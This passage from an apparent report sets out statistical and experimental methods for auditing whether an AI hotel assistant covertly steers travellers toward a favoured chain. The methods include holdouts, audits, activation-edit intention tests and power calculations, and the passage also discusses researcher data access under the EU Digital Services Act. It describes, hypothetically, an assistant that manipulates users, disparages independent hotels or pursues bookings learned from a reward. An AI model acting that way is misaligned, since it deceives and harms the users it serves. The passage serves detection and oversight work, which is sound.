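An audit and a holdout together measure how often a recommendation changes a booking. Suppose the operator randomly assigns both travellers and audit accounts to versions of the assistant with and without the suspected behaviour. If the behaviour raises the recommendation rate by ten percentage points and the booking rate by one, about one in ten of the extra recommendations changed a booking. This assumes that the behaviour affects bookings only through recommendations. If the assistant also disparages independent hotels, part of the increase in bookings comes from that.

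The ratio is much less certain than either result. With 290 accounts and 14,700 travellers per group, each estimate has a standard error more than a third of its size, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3% to 36%. Ten times as many audit accounts would narrow the interval to between 3% and 18%, and narrowing it further would require more travellers.

To find out whether training caused the influence, the operator can repeat the holdout after a training change. Suppose the assistant added nothing to the chain's bookings in spring and one percentage point in autumn, while the standing instructions stayed the same. The instructions alone cannot explain the increase. The new training could, but so could changes in the market or in the assistant's users over the summer. This design needs a large sample because the spring and autumn estimates each have their own error.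 Detecting a one-point difference between the two effects takes about 29,500 travellers in each of four groups, or 118,000 in total.

An operator who can still run the old model needs only a quarter as many travellers. It randomly assigns them to four versions: the old or the new model, each with or without the instruction to favour the chain. Each traveller then contributes to two comparisons, so about 7,400 per version are enough to detect a one-point effect of the update or of the instruction. Testing whether the update strengthened the instruction's effect would again take 118,000 travellers in total to detect a one-point difference. The experiment could not show that retraining with the same recipe would produce the same preference, however many travellers it included.

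Combining the intention test with edits to activations helps because the two methods have different weaknesses. An added sentence can give unintended hints about the traveller, while an edit can disturb other things the model has inferred. Suppose that telling the assistant about a booking with the chain, and editing its activations to represent one, each reduce recommendations of the chain from 30% to 10%. Suppose also that recommendations stay at 30% after an edit representing a booking at an independent hotel, and after a random edit of the same size. A hint in the sentence or general disruption would not easily explain these results, and the assistant is probably recommending the chain to get the booking. Detecting a fall from 30% to 10% takes only about 60 conversations per version, though they should cover many different trips.

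### A sequence of tests for the hotel assistant

An outside auditor can start by pasting descriptions of two hotels into the assistant, attaching the chain's name to one of them at random, and asking which to book. An assistant that ignores the name will pick the named hotel half the time, and about 200 requests are enough to detect a rate of 60%. If the name makes no difference, a preference for the brand is much less likely, and the chain may appear often in ordinary answers because of its prices, ratings or locations. The auditor should still repeat the test with accounts that pose as vulnerable or loyal customers.

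If the name does matter, the operator can test whether travellers respond by randomly giving some of them a version that ranks hotels only by what they asked for. If the chain's share of bookings is 10% in that group and 11% among the others, the assistant is steering people. If the shares are the same and the estimate is precise, the recommendations are biased but the bias has no measurable effect on these users. The operator should repeat the experiment with new users before accepting that conclusion, because long-standing users may have kept a preference they acquired earlier, as participants apparently did when they switched off X's algorithm.

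Next, the operator removes only the instruction to favour the chain. If the share falls from 11% to 10%, the instruction caused the extra bookings, and investigators can look for the commission contract or other evidence of its purpose. If the share stays at 11%, they should suspect training, whatever the contract contains. A fall to 10.5% would suggest that both contributed, but detecting each half-point effect takes nearly 60,000 travellers per group.

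The developer can then retrain small copies of the model with and without the booking reward. If the preference for the chain appears only in the copies trained with the reward, training on bookings caused it. If it appears in every copy, removing the reward would not eliminate it.

The intention test comes last because it addresses why the assistant behaves as it does, and the earlier steps must first show that there is behaviour to explain. If the assistant keeps promoting the chain whatever the traveller has booked, it is probably repeating a habit. If it seems to be aiming at bookings for the chain, investigators should repeat the test without the operator's instruction, because an assistant that was only following that instruction could produce the same result.

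A sequence of tests can miss steering even if each test is reasonably powerful. If three independent tests each have 80% power, the chance that all three detect a real effect is 0.8³, or 51%. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 93% power in each test, which takes roughly 50% more users.

### Many outcomes and many subgroups

The operator might also check whether the assistant affects prices paid, cancellations, length of stay and many other outcomes. With 20 independent outcomes, no real effects and a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. At the resulting threshold of 0.25%, detecting the one-point rise in bookings takes 28,000 travellers per group instead of 14,700. It is usually better to choose the chain's share of bookings as the main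 outcome before looking at the data, and to use the other outcomes only to suggest hypotheses for a later study.

Correcting for multiple comparisons matters even more when searching a company's past experiments. If a researcher obtained 10,000 A/B tests, none of which affected the chain's bookings, about 250 would still show a statistically significant increase by chance.

An average effect also doesn't show who was steered. A one-point rise could mean that the assistant slightly influenced everyone, or that it raised the chain's share by 20 points among only 5% of travellers. Suppose that 2% of travellers are susceptible, as in the most selective simulation by Williams and colleagues, and that the assistant raises the chain's share among them from 10% to 30%. The chain's overall share then rises by 0.4 points, which takes about 90,000 travellers per group to detect. A test restricted to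 susceptible travellers would need only 59 per group.

It is difficult to know which travellers are susceptible. If a questionnaire selects travellers of whom one in four is susceptible, the average effect among them is five points, which takes about 680 people per group to detect. The operator could also divide all travellers into 50 equal segments by traits recorded before the experiment and test each segment with a Bonferroni correction. If one segment contained exactly the susceptible 2%, about 6,400 travellers per group would be enough to detect the effect in that segment, compared with 90,000 for the average effect across all travellers. Real segments will match the susceptible travellers less closely, and the advantage shrinks quickly as the match gets worse. An operator who tries many ways of dividing travellers should search in one half of the data and confirm any finding in the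 other half.

### What a null result rules out

If the equal-split experiment finds no difference, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to +0.7 points, which excludes the one-point rise. If it finds a difference of 0.6 points, the interval runs from −0.1 to +1.3. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the first rules out a one-point rise. A company that wants to show its assistant is harmless should therefore state in advance how large an effect would matter and report the whole interval. If the assistant has no effect, an experiment of this size has about an 80% chance of excluding a one-point rise.

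The interval applies only to the outcome, period and people in the experiment. Sigerson and colleagues report that effects at Pandora could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. If the assistant's influence grew as fast, an upper limit of 0.7 points after two months would be compatible with an effect of 1.4 points after a year. Travellers may also come to believe that independent hotels are unsafe without changing their bookings.

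A null result in an audit applies only to the requests and personas that the auditor tried. A log analysis with stored alternatives can give a null result even if the assistant always recommends the chain, because the analyst then has no pairs to compare. If a probe detects nothing, there may have been no steering, or the steering may have looked different from the labelled examples.

### Who can get the data

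The most informative of these tests need the operator's cooperation. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the access that different auditors typically have. A company's own teams can examine the model and its training. Independent auditors trusted by the company usually work with documentation and controlled tests, and regulators may also see logs or the model's internals. Outside researchers and users generally see only the system's inputs and outputs, which limits them to audits, simple intention tests and experiments with recruited users.

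The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers more access to data, but only for services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data on these services, and researchers from non-profit organizations can use it. Article 40(4) covers non-public data and is open only to vetted researchers, who must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the company is established decides whether to demand the data, normally within 80 working days. Applications opened in late October 2025.

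The data could be very useful for detecting steering. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 1 July 2025, which sets out the procedure, lists individual histories of what users saw and did, data used to personalize recommendations, and A/B test results. Companies cannot automatically refuse a request for commercial reasons. But Article 40 covers data that companies hold, and a company can object that the requested data does not exist. Researchers could therefore ask for the results of an old holdout, but apparently could not make a company run a new one or store alternative answers for them. The list does not include model weights or activations, but it gives only examples. Peers (2026) points out in *Digital Services Act* that regulators can go further, since very large services must explain their algorithms to them.

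Getting the data has been slow. One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven counts, including proof of the team's status and its independence from commercial interests. According to the European Commission, regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Bruns's conference notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026) report that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in mid-September that regulators had not yet approved any.

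*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) contradicts Weller's account, saying that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) access to study Google's AI summaries. AlgorithmWatch announced only that it had made a request, so Weller is probably right.

Article 40 has only begun to apply to chatbots. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, with the additional duties due by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unsettled whether the designation also covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. They argue that it might, because a company has to assess risks from "related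 systems" as well as from the designated service. If that argument fails, researchers could request data on which hotels ChatGPT finds in a search, but perhaps not on how it persuades a user to choose one.

Whether Article 40 covers the hotel assistant would depend on who runs it. It would not apply to a separate company with a few million users. Booking.com is already on the Commission's list, so an assistant built into its site might count as a related system. Researchers would still have to connect their request to one of the systemic risks in the Act, and for a hidden preference for one hotel chain, the most likely is harm to consumer protection.
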